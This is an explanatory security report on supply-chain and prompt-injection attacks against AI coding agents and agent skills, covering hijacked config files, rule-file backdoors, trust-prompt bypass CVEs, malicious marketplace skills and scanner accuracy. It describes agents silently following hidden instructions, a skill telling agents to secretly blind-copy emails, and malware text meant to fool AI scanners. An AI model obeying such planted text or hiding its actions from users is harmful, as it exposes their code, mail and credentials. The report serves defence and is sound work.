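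Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files that sent Claude Code's requests to little-known outside services. They treat the files as examples of hijacking, and one of the services had no identifiable legal owner and accepted only cryptocurrency. But both files also supplied their own API key, which someone trying to steal keys would not need to do. The files may have come from resellers of cheap access whose customers installed them willingly. Those customers would still be sending their prompts and source code to a stranger, who could also alter the replies and therefore the code the agent writes.

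Criminals also steal genuine configuration files. SecurityBrief, summarising a Google report, writes that credential-stealing malware now looks for coding assistants' configuration files because they may contain readable API keys and routing settings. A key is safer in the operating system's password store than in a project file.

### Instructions that only steer the model

The worm's Cursor rule instructed the agent to run the credential stealer to "initialize the project environment" and described this as necessary for the editor to work properly. As with tool poisoning, the attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run the command. Neither Fogel nor SafeDep reports how often that happened.

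An instruction file can do damage without running anything on the developer's machine. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025), published on 18 March 2025, describes such an attack, called the "Rules File Backdoor". Researchers at the security company Pillar Security hid instructions in a rule file using characters that a computer reads but a screen does not show. When they asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor to write a web page, both added a script from an outside address, as the hidden text instructed. According to SC Media, neither mentioned the script in its reply.

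The extra script was visible in the finished page's code even though the instructions that produced it were hidden, so the attack depends on developers accepting an agent's code without reading it. It also depends on the model, and a demonstration from March 2025 is weak evidence of how current models behave. A tool can help by displaying or removing invisible characters, but a well-written visible instruction may steer a model just as effectively, and the agent has to read the file to be useful.

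Attackers have tried the method outside research. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a text file written to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. Forever Security found the file in a Downloads folder, which most people wouldn't think of as a project, and reported it on 22 October. An agent that searches widely for context can pick up instructions from places where its user never meant to keep any.

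A hook can also steer the model, because Claude Code passes the output of a start-up hook to the model. Fogel considers this unreliable, since Claude may recognise the text as an attack and show it to the user. An attacker who can already run commands has little need to steer the model.

### Ways around the question

Two flaws in Cursor became public in August 2025. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) disclosed the first, CurXecute, on 1 August. It began with prompt injection, in which a model follows planted text as an instruction. The text led Cursor's agent to add an entry to the file that lists the editor's MCP servers, and Cursor ran the entry's start command. According to SecurityWeek, Cursor did not require the user's approval before the agent created that file.

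An attacker using CurXecute didn't need to find another bug in Cursor, because prompt injection is a general weakness of models that read outside text. Cursor's advisory makes the attack sound harder than it was by describing CurXecute as dangerous "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". Abu gives 1.3 as the fixed version, but AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* lists 1.3.9, which is the safer minimum.

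The other flaw, MCPoison, let an attacker change an MCP server after a user had approved it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* on 5 August that Cursor asked about an MCP server in a shared project only once. An attacker could add a harmless server, wait until a colleague had accepted it, and then replace its start command, which Cursor would run without asking again. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) confirms that version 1.3 fixed this, and links to a July 2026 report of further critical flaws in Cursor.

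Donenfeld and Vanunu found their first flaw in Claude Code in July 2025. They wrote a project hook that opened the Calculator program, started the agent and agreed to trust the folder. They had read in the trust dialog that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected another question before the command ran, but Calculator opened at once. Anthropic acknowledged in its advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, that the warning "did not properly document" what agreeing would allow. The company fixed the flaw by rewriting the warning.

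That September they found a way to bypass the approval prompt. A project could declare an MCP server in one file and approve it in another, using a setting meant to spare teams from approving the same servers on every machine. In their test, Calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

More flaws of this kind followed:

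- In November 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) reported that settings for Yarn, an alternative to npm, could run code when Claude Code merely checked which version of Yarn was installed.
- A project could set its own permissions to the most generous mode, and Claude Code would then skip the trust question. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* gives the fixed version as 2.1.53.
- A project could contain a file that made Claude Code mistake it for a folder the user already trusted. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's location, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026).

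| Flaw | Made public | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurXecute, CVE-2025-54135 | 1 August 2025 | Cursor 1.2.1 and earlier | 1.3 or 1.3.9, depending on the source |
| MCPoison, CVE-2025-54136 | 5 August 2025 | Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier | 1.3 |
| Unclear trust warning, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 29 August 2025 | Claude Code before 1.0.87 | 1.0.87 |
| Self-approving MCP servers, CVE-2025-59536 | 3 October 2025 | Claude Code before 1.0.111 | 1.0.111 |
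| Key sent before trust, CVE-2026-21852 | 21 January 2026 | Claude Code releases before the fix | 28 December 2025 |
| Self-granted permissions, CVE-2026-33068 | March 2026 | Claude Code before 2.1.53 | 2.1.53 |
| False trusted location, CVE-2026-40068 | 5 May 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 | 2.1.84 |

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic published five advisories about project files that took effect before the trust question or without it. This may partly reflect how closely researchers were examining a popular product, but it also results from how agents start. An agent has to read some settings and call other programs to start, and each of these steps can let a project's files take effect before the user has answered. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* traces one such flaw to a setting that names a script for fetching the user's API key. Claude Code ran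 the script during normal start-up.

Other agents have the same problem. Ankura's *AI Coding Assistants and Trusted Developer Tools Become New Security Targets* describes flaws in six, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. These agents processed settings from a project's hidden .git folder, where Git keeps its own records, and ran the attacker's commands without asking. Downloading a project through Git normally creates new settings in that folder instead of copying the sender's. A project that arrives as a ZIP file or through a shared drive can include the sender's settings, so it deserves more suspicion.

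Automatic updates deliver these fixes, provided the updates come from a trustworthy source. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's own marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, as versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. An Anthropic employee said the copies in the company's official channels were safe.

Updating Claude Code does not remove the main risk, because it is designed to run hooks in folders the user trusts. SafeDep connects the worm's Claude Code hook with CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, but Anthropic had fixed both vulnerabilities months before the worm appeared. A fully updated version would still have run the hook for anyone who trusted the folder.

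### How planted files spread

Configuration files also help attackers who are already on a machine. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises what Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 about TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM. TeamPCP's credential stealer, which Google calls Dustmaker, adds or changes files in the hidden project folders of coding assistants. Developers expect those folders to contain files they didn't write, so a new one attracts little attention. The group sells the AI credentials it steals to other criminals.

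SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* warns that deleting a malicious package may leave its hook in the project, ready to run at the next session. According to Tenable, the Miasma worm goes beyond a single project, searching the user's whole home folder for AI tools' settings files and adding its command to each one it finds.

The worm uses the victim's GitHub token to list every repository the token can change, then commits its configuration files to them. A colleague who opens one of those projects becomes the next victim. Fogel counts 73 Microsoft repositories that the worm reached in June. In one of them, the attacker used a token stolen earlier from a genuine contributor. Removing the original package from npm or PyPI doesn't end the outbreak, because the worm can now spread without it.

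For the company with the email assistant, one careless opening could be enough, because the developer's GitHub token can change the assistant's code.

KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) summarises what Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November about a suspected North Korean state-backed group that also used this method, targeting cryptocurrency companies. The group first deceived employees with fake recruiters and fake meeting pages. Once it had access to the companies' private repositories, it changed the Claude Code settings there so that starting the agent downloaded a backdoor, without needing a flaw in Claude Code.

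Planted files are poor evidence of who planted them. Google expects others to copy TeamPCP because its malware is now open source, and the author names on commits are unreliable too. Fogel found a commit under the name "claude" that looked like the work of an AI agent, but Git accepts any author name unless the project requires verified signatures.

Fogel advises anyone who finds these files to revoke the GitHub token only after disconnecting the machine and removing a program installed by Hades. That program deletes the user's files if the stolen token stops working.

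### Why people say yes

SafeDep compares the trust question to a cookie banner, which people dismiss to get on with their work. Fogel believes that developers grant trust by reflex for their own company's projects. Neither offers measurements, but users do have little information when they answer. The question covers a whole folder and usually appears before they have read anything in it. Declining may also leave them unable to use the tool they just opened.

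A careful user can answer a trust prompt correctly and still be harmed. A developer who trusts a colleague's project is making a reasonable judgement about the colleague, but that judgement fails if someone else is using the colleague's token. Tools also usually remember the answer, so it applies to future changes.

Trust prompts would be more useful if agents showed the exact command a project would run, as MCP's security guide already requires for one-click server installation, and asked again whenever the command changed. Most people still couldn't tell from the command "node .github/setup.js" what the 4.3 MB program it starts would do. VS Code's Restricted Mode is a better solution because it lets people read and edit an unfamiliar project with its tasks disabled, so a developer who only wants to look around has no reason to grant trust.

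### A procedure for reviewers

The safest order is to read first, open the project with limited powers next, and run it last, somewhere that holds nothing of value.

1. Look at the files on the hosting site or in a plain text viewer, with hidden files visible. The folders to check are .claude, .gemini, .cursor, .vscode, .idea and .devcontainer, along with the files .mcp.json and AGENTS.md and the scripts in package.json. Any command, web address or permission setting needs an explanation.
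2. Open the project in VS Code's Restricted Mode and keep it there while reading. Do not start a coding agent in the folder yet.
3. Run the project, or an agent in it, only in a disposable environment such as a temporary virtual machine. Give it no SSH keys, GitHub token or cloud login. If the agent needs a model key, use a separate one with a low spending limit and no access to shared files.
4. In the team's own projects, require a named person to approve every change to these files.
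5. Use central settings to control what agents may run on all the company's machines.

Starting the coding agent in the project's folder is what triggers a hook, so asking the agent whether the project is safe can't replace the first step. A separate AI scanner, such as the Google one that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend, avoids this problem and can detect harmful intent in a file that contains no known malware. However, Fogel reports that the worm's program began with a comment meant to make such scanners call the file clean, and that another version tried to make them refuse to examine it. A favourable verdict from a model therefore shouldn't be the only check. SafeDep suggests a plain text search for the settings that make commands run automatically, which also finds copies of the worm whose main program has a new name.

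Restricted Mode applies only to VS Code. A coding agent that the developer starts in a separate terminal window shows its own trust prompt and uses its own settings.

For the fourth step, GitHub's CODEOWNERS feature assigns people to particular files, and KIberblick recommends it for agents' settings. The project must also require those people's approval and block direct changes to the main branch, or an attacker with a stolen token can skip the review. Reviewers should be wary of changes that look routine. The commit to mantine-datatable was titled "chore: update dependencies" and had GitHub's automation service as its named author, but it changed editor and agent settings, which a dependency update does not need to change.

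Central settings suit companies with many developers. In Claude Code, an administrator can use the allowManagedHooksOnly setting to block all hooks except those the company has approved. This would have stopped the worm's Claude Code hook even if the user had trusted the folder and the change had come from a colleague's account. The setting doesn't cover VS Code tasks, test scripts or instruction files, which each need their own rule. Teams that rely on project hooks for formatting or testing would also have to get them approved centrally, which takes time but gives someone a reason to review them.

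A disposable environment protects in the most cases because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but it can still fail if files leave it. SoftwareSeni's *443 Malicious ZIP Files* describes research by Cymulate on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, in which code confined to a sandbox wrote a command into the project's settings. The agent ran that command outside the sandbox the next time the developer started it. GitLab lists Claude Code's version of this flaw as fixed in 2.1.2, but a developer can cause the same result by copying a finished project from the temporary machine to a laptop. It is safer to copy out only the source files needed, after reading them, and to delete the rest with the machine.

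## Installing agent skills

People install an agent skill because they want their agent to follow its instructions, whereas a developer who opens a stranger's project usually wants the code, not its instructions to agents. By installing the refund skill, the email assistant's owners have let a stranger direct a program that reads customers' mail.

### What a skill contains and when an agent loads it

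Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), several dozen agent products now support it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex. A skill is a folder that needs only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a short description followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold other documents, data files and scripts.

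An agent loads a skill in stages to save space in the model's context:

1. At start-up, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill.
2. When a request arrives, the model decides from the descriptions which skill fits, and the agent reads that skill's SKILL.md in full.
3. If the instructions refer to another document, the agent opens it when the task calls for it. If they call for a script, the agent runs the script and gives the model only the output.

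A skill's author writes its description, and so has some control over when the model selects it. The model also can't detect harmful code in a script it never reads.

A skill's permissions depend on the program that runs it. The same skill runs in a sandbox when used through Anthropic's API, but has the user's own permissions in Claude Code. Authors can list the tools a skill needs in the "allowed-tools" field, but the standard does not require enforcement. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the list, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. They also note that users approve a skill by its identity, so the approval carries over if the author later changes the contents.

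### Harm written in plain English

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a malicious skill on a public marketplace. It instructed agents to blind-copy an outsider on emails to multiple recipients, without asking the user or mentioning it. The postmark-mcp package blind-copied emails with a line of code, but this skill had no code for a code scanner to examine. A scanner that reads English would still have to work out whose address it was, because a legitimate skill might copy emails to the company's own archive.

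Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 harmful or risky features in the malicious skills they confirmed. They found 84.2% of these features in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in program code, and conclude that scanners need to understand language. This is only partly right, because a SKILL.md file can also contain commands. The most common feature, with 159 instances, was downloading a script from the internet and running it, which a plain text search can often find. About a third of the features (209) were instructions meant to manipulate the agent. A scanner that skips text files will miss both the commands and the manipulative instructions in them, but only some of these require a language model to judge.

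Often the harm in a skill becomes clear only when someone reads its instructions and code together. In one cloned presentation skill, an attacker added three lines to a file of almost 500 to make the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The instruction looks reasonable without the script, and the script could be a legitimate backup tool if the user had asked for one.

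### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in early 2026 publishers there did not need a formal review, a signature or a declaration of what their skill could access. According to OpenSourceMalware, a first group of 28 malicious skills appeared on 27–29 January 2026, and a second group of 386 appeared in the three days from 31 January. The skills in both groups posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and stole passwords, wallet keys and SSH keys.

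The usual method was a fake prerequisite. A skill offered to do something useful, such as summarising YouTube videos, but first told the user or the agent to install another program, which was the malware. VirusTotal (2026) notes that people are used to setup steps like these and trust them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc. The method remained typical of malicious skills on ClawHub, where *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of the 703 it examined (86.3%).

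Published totals for ClawHub range from 76 to 1,184 because they count different things:

- Koi (2026) raised its figure from 341 to 824 on 16 February. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from 11.9% to less than 8%.
- The security company Antiy counted 1,184 in the marketplace's historical records, according to Bhardwaj.
- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) gives 76, which covers only the skills its researchers had time to confirm by hand.
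- Bitdefender's early estimate, which Unit 42 reports, was a share of about 17% of the skills it analysed.

In response, OpenClaw announced that it was having VirusTotal scan every skill on the marketplace. The system looks up each skill's hash in VirusTotal's records. If it finds no match or no earlier AI analysis, it uploads the whole skill for a language model to examine, according to TechInformed. OpenClaw also began rescanning all active skills daily. It warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", ITDigest reports.

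Later tests supported the warning. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 searched in seven registries. Of these, 262 were in ClawHub and two other registries that already ran security checks. In June, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reported that deliberately harmful test skills had passed the scanners used by ClawHub and skills.sh, a marketplace run by the web company Vercel.

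### What do the 1.7 million installs count?

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh that began with clean skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to 2 July, when an attacker copied the whole public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a harmful setup guide, so the skills changed after some users had already accepted them.

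The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide instructed the agent to run a command that downloaded and ran a program to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. Someone who read only SKILL.md would not have seen the command.

The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI that July. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed harmful for three weeks. More people watch PyPI, and its scanners had code to examine. Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

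By then the marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls them downloads in its headline, although the article explains that the figure does not count unique users. It adds up the install counters for all the skills in the family, so a person who installed six is counted six times.

In Zenity's screenshots, the leading skill had about 7,800 installs on 11 July, and the six listed skills together had 46,600, an average of almost 7,800 each. The counts are most likely this even because nearly every user or automated system installed the whole set at once. Some counters later reached nearly 300,000. If the family still had six skills, 1.7 million installs would correspond to about 283,000 installations of the set.

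Even that figure isn't a count of victims, because it includes repeat and automated installs, as postmark-mcp's download count did, and an attacker can inflate it. At first, the theft also required an agent to follow the setup guide, but on 30 July the attacker added a script that ran when someone installed the copied Paperclip program. Zenity does not know how many people the campaign harmed.

### Malicious or only vulnerable?

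A malicious skill is written to do harm, while a vulnerable skill has an honest author but contains a mistake that someone could exploit. A company can fix or restrict a vulnerable skill, but should remove a malicious one and assume it has already stolen something. A buyer can't learn how common attacks are from surveys that combine the two.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, dead links, very short skills and those not in English, then analysed the remaining 31,132 with fixed rules and language models, and flagged 26.1%. That figure is a share of the 31,132 skills analysed, though other papers, including Bhardwaj's, give it as a share of all 42,447.

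The researchers define "vulnerability" to include malicious code, careless code and patterns that might enable harm. A skill could count as vulnerable because it did not pin the versions of its dependencies. They write that 5.2% of skills had severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but one of these patterns was collecting secrets from environment variables, and many legitimate scripts get their API keys the same way. The scanner did not run the skills. On 200 human-labelled skills, 86.7% of its alerts were correct and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, but the labels did not separate malice from carelessness.

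Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for malicious skills in a crawl of the same two marketplaces a month later, when the marketplaces held 98,380 skills. They used fixed patterns and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They then ran each of these several times in an isolated container with fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds, and recorded its behaviour. Two researchers separately reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills. A single publisher had produced 85 of the 157 from one template, each posing as a different brand.

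The figure of 157 is a lower bound. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that passed the first stage, and a one-minute test is too short to expose malware that delays its activity. They also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the full group would add about 78. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that had not run during the test. The paper's appendix calls these skills "dormant malware". Counting them would raise the total to about 4,000, but the label is too strong because nobody saw them do harm, and legitimate programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions.

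Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for credential leaks in a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP in February 2026. They found 437 vulnerable skills and 83 malicious ones, which they counted separately. The most common mistake was printing a secret in a debugging message. In an ordinary program this may only put the secret in a log, but agents pass a script's output to the model, which can repeat it to anyone who asks.

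| Skills examined | How | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31,132, December 2025 | Rules and language models, without running the skills | 26.1% flagged | Malice, mistakes and risky patterns together |
| 98,380, January 2026 | Patterns and a language model, then test runs and human review | 157 (0.16%) | Confirmed malice |
| 17,022, February 2026 | Text and code analysis, test runs and human review | 437 (2.6%) | Mistakes that leak credentials |
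| The same 17,022 | The same | 83 (0.49%) | Confirmed malice |

The malicious share in the last row is three times the January share, although Chen and colleagues looked only for credential leaks. Copying may explain part of the difference, because they found one malicious program in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. The three studies share several authors and at least one marketplace, so they do not confirm each other independently.

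### One alert in eight

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If exactly 157 of 98,380 skills are malicious, the scanner will catch about 141 of them and wrongly flag about 982 of the other 98,223. About one in eight of its roughly 1,123 alerts will be correct.

The scanner's error rate is small, but malicious skills are so rare here that harmless ones produce most of the alerts. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub in early February. The same scanner would have caught 307 of those and wrongly flagged only 25 harmless skills, so about 92% of its alerts would have been right. If the larger collection contains more than 157 malicious skills, more than one in eight alerts there will be right.

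These odds cause more trouble for a marketplace than for a customer. The marketplace has to review almost a thousand harmless skills that the scanner flags, or remove them unfairly. A company that considers 50 skills a year can expect one false alarm every two years, so it can refuse every flagged skill with little loss.

A clean scan also lowers the risk that a skill is malicious. The assumed scanner would pass about 97,000 skills, 16 of them malicious, which reduces the risk from one in 627 to about one in 6,000. This holds only if attackers do not adapt, and they can test a skill against a public scanner and revise it before they publish.

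### Which kind of scanner?

Static scanners examine a skill's files without running them. Matching fixed patterns is fast and takes little computing power, but it produces many false alarms because legitimate documentation also mentions passwords, downloads and system commands. Liu, Chen and colleagues calculated that even if Cisco's pattern-based scanner had caught every malicious skill in their collection, at most 1.1% of its alerts could have been correct.

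In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the false alarms of pattern matching while keeping its speed. SkillGate first searches a skill for 530 patterns. If it finds none, it lets the skill through. Otherwise it sends the passages around the matches to a language model, which decides whether they are dangerous. They compared SkillGate with two other scanners on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that people had written for testing. The last column of this table applies each result to a collection of 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious.

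| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Language-model calls for 1,650 skills | Alerts that would be right at 157 in 98,380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawVet, patterns only | 89.3% | 50.4% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Cisco, fixed rules (medium severity and above) | 47.3% | 17.4% | 0 | 0.4% |
| Cisco with a language model | 18.0% | 0.73% | 1,650 | 3.8% |
| SkillGate's patterns only | 90.0% | 27.1% | 0 | 0.5% |
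| SkillGate's model reading up to the whole file | 80.4% | 1.76% | 1,650 | 6.8% |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 540 | 9.8% |

In the test, 87.5% of SkillGate's alerts were correct. The share was that high because one file in eleven was malicious; in the larger collection, about one alert in ten would be correct. SkillGate took about 0.8 seconds per skill on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for Cisco's scanner with a model, and used 77% less model input than reading the files in full. It still missed almost a quarter of the malicious skills, and the researchers assumed an attacker who did not know about SkillGate.

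Yang, Fu and colleagues call SkillGate a runtime tool because it runs alongside the agent and can intercept a skill on its way to the model. But it examines the skill's text and does not monitor what the agent or a script does afterwards, so it offers no protection once it has let a harmful skill through.

Bhardwaj takes a more formal approach with SkillFortify, a static tool designed to prove that a skill can't use more access than it declares. It raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but this test is too small to show that the tool would avoid the base-rate problem in a large marketplace. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have about a one in fifteen chance of the same result.

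*MalSkills* reports a more encouraging result from real registries. Its tool flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and people confirmed that 400 of those (nearly two in three) were malicious. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the tool missed.

A sandbox run gives stronger evidence because it can catch a skill sending a fake key to an outside server. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that 99.6% of the skills their full process flagged as malicious were malicious, but they tested it on an even mix of harmless skills and malicious ones that the same process had already confirmed. The process took about 72 hours on a 64-core server, and two people reviewed all 762 suspicious results. A sandbox can miss an attack that needs a particular request, a second session or more time.

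A company considering a few skills can combine all three methods. A static scan takes seconds, a test run may take an hour, and a person can read most skills in full. A marketplace with 100,000 skills needs automatic filters to select which ones to examine that closely.

### Accepting or refusing a skill

Trail of Bits advises against using public marketplaces for agents that handle sensitive work. It recommends that companies keep their own collection of approved skills, fix their versions and control who can update them. For a small company, this could work as follows:

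1. **Decide whether to write it instead.** Many skills are a page or two of instructions. An employee who knows the task can often write a better one in an afternoon.
2. **Find the real publisher.** Follow a link from the product's own documentation, since lookalike names work for skills as well as packages. Ignore install counts and trending lists.
3. **Download the folder without installing it, and read every file.** This includes the scripts, secondary documents and any other skills it refers to. Refuse the skill if it downloads and runs a program from an unfamiliar address, tells the agent to hide something from the user, or contains a program that nobody can read. Also refuse it if it needs access that its description doesn't explain.
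4. **Scan it.** Refuse a flagged skill unless someone can explain the alert from the files. If the scan is clean, continue with the remaining steps.
5. **Run it in a disposable environment with fake credentials.** Try several ordinary requests and one that makes the agent follow the setup instructions. Record the files it opens and the addresses it contacts.
6. **Save the approved copy and its hash.** Install only that copy, and repeat these steps for every update. If the skill fetches a program or further instructions when it runs, the hash does not cover them, so save those too or remove the step.

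For the email assistant, the first step is probably enough. The company knows its own refund policy better than a stranger, and the developer can write a short script that looks up an order. That script needs a database account that can read orders and nothing else. If the company keeps the marketplace skill, it should at least limit that skill's script to the same kind of account.

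## Weighing component attacks against prompt-level attacks

If the company writes its own refund skill, it removes one stranger's instructions from its assistant, but customers can still send the assistant any text they like. The developer has a few hours a week for security and can use them to review packages or to limit what a hostile email can make the assistant do. Knowing why an attacker would choose one route over the other helps with that decision.

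A prompt-level attack works through text given to a model. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give help that its maker has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attack reaches the model in an email or other outside text. Prompt injection is the greater worry for the email assistant, because criminals usually jailbreak models through their own accounts. Tool poisoning is both a component attack and a prompt-level attack, since the text arrives with a component but works only if the model follows it.

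### Why attack a component?

Malicious code in a library runs without persuading the model, and it runs close to where secrets are stored. The March LiteLLM malware searched for more than 50 categories of secrets, by Trend Micro's count. If it found an AWS key, it used the key to request more secrets from AWS Secrets Manager. Malicious instructions in an email, by contrast, can reach only what the assistant's tools can reach, which may be only a mailbox.

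One release can also reach many machines. The two malicious LiteLLM uploads in March led to more than 119,000 downloads. Attackers can then use what they steal to carry out the next attack. Earlier in the same campaign, according to Trend Micro, a worm used stolen npm tokens to infect 28 packages in under a minute.

A compromised component can give attackers lasting access. Outside build pipelines, the LiteLLM malware installed a background service, disguised as system monitoring, that checked the attackers' server for a new program about every 50 minutes. The service restarted with the machine, and uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed it. An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the agent saves it in its memory or in an instruction file.

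### Why attack through text?

To poison an established package, an attacker needs control of its publishing account or build pipeline, whereas sending the assistant an email takes only an email address. The company can't close the email route without switching the product off, because the assistant's job is to read messages from strangers.

Prompt-level attacks also let an attacker choose the victim. The attacker can email one company and mention its products, customers and refund policy, whereas a poisoned release affects whoever installs it.

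Registries can withdraw a bad release. In the two LiteLLM attacks of 2026, PyPI quarantined the bad releases after about 2.5 hours and 1.75 hours. There is no equivalent way to withdraw a malicious prompt. A model's maker can train the next version to resist it, but an attacker can reword it in seconds, and a filter that blocks one wording may miss the next.

Criminals can benefit from a bad release even if it is soon removed, because stealing credentials takes seconds. But its short life greatly reduces the risk to a company that rarely installs anything new, since the company will probably miss it.

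### How often does prompt injection work?

The answer depends heavily on the model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests of poisoned tools, attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 43.7% against Mistral Large 3. These figures are only a rough guide for the email assistant, because a model may be harder to attack through a stranger's email than through a tool it has been told to use, and because newer models have appeared since.

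A real attacker can also keep trying. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that about 18% of first attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the figure rose to about 79%, or 57% with safeguards. In a coding environment, no attack worked, even after 200 attempts.

If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 20 or 30 attempts. The actual success rate was only 79% after 200, so attacks nearly always failed in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. A defender therefore can't calculate yearly risk by simply multiplying the one-attempt rate. The more useful figure in a system card is the success rate for repeated attempts on the kind of task the company's agent does, with the safeguards the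 company will use.

### What did Google see attackers do?

The idea that attackers prefer components draws heavily on Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report. According to the report, attackers had made no breakthrough in getting past the core safeguards of the leading models and were "instead" using traditional supply-chain tactics to get into AI systems.

Google had direct evidence for the second half of that claim. Mandiant had responded to many break-ins linked to TeamPCP's campaign and found attackers trying to move from compromised AI software into the wider network. The criminals made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups.

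The word "instead" suggests that attackers turned to components because models had become too hard to attack. That is an inference, since the report gives no count of injection attempts, no success rates and no statement from an attacker about why they chose one route. The first half of the claim also doesn't mean that prompts never work. The same report describes hackers giving a model a false expert role to get help with finding vulnerabilities, and Android malware whose built-in prompt used a harmless persona to get past a model's safety filters. Google had seen no general method of defeating frontier models, but an attacker doesn't need one to make a single email assistant forward a message.

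Google also wrote that the LiteLLM theft "could" expose many AI keys, and that intruders "could" use a company's internal models to find and collect sensitive files. It did not report seeing intruders use models this way.

By September the evidence about TeamPCP was stronger. Coker reports that Google found the group got in mainly through AI environments and software dependencies. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) adds that the group had more than half a dozen methods for attacking or exploiting AI tools and open-source development practices. Google's statements about causes and the future were again judgements. It thought faster, AI-assisted programming had probably reduced scrutiny of outside packages, and that other criminals would probably copy TeamPCP.

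The September report also described a gang that used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. SecurityWeek identifies the gang as TeamPCP, but Coker, describing the same report, mentions only a financially motivated attacker and discusses TeamPCP separately. The case is therefore weak evidence of what TeamPCP can do.

In November the subject changed to automated attacks. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which worked fast but left obvious traces. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the framework exploited flaws that already had a fix, without human input. The term "fully automated" needs some care, because according to *Google* (Mancini, 2026), an article for The Hill, the stage of automation that Google's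 analysts say attackers have reached still involves at least one human operator.

In this kind of attack, the attackers' system analyzes a software update to identify the flaw it fixed, then looks for people who haven't installed the update. This requires neither a poisoned release nor a message to the victim's model, so Google's November findings provide little evidence about whether criminals prefer component attacks to prompt-level attacks. The findings do, however, strengthen the case for exempting security fixes from a dependency cooldown.

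Google's September report also probably under-represents successful injections, though nobody knows by how much. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the report's sources as Mandiant's incident work, Google's tracking of attackers, and activity detected through Google's own platforms and security systems. A company calls in investigators when it finds ransomware on its servers, but it may never notice that its assistant forwarded three customer emails to a stranger.

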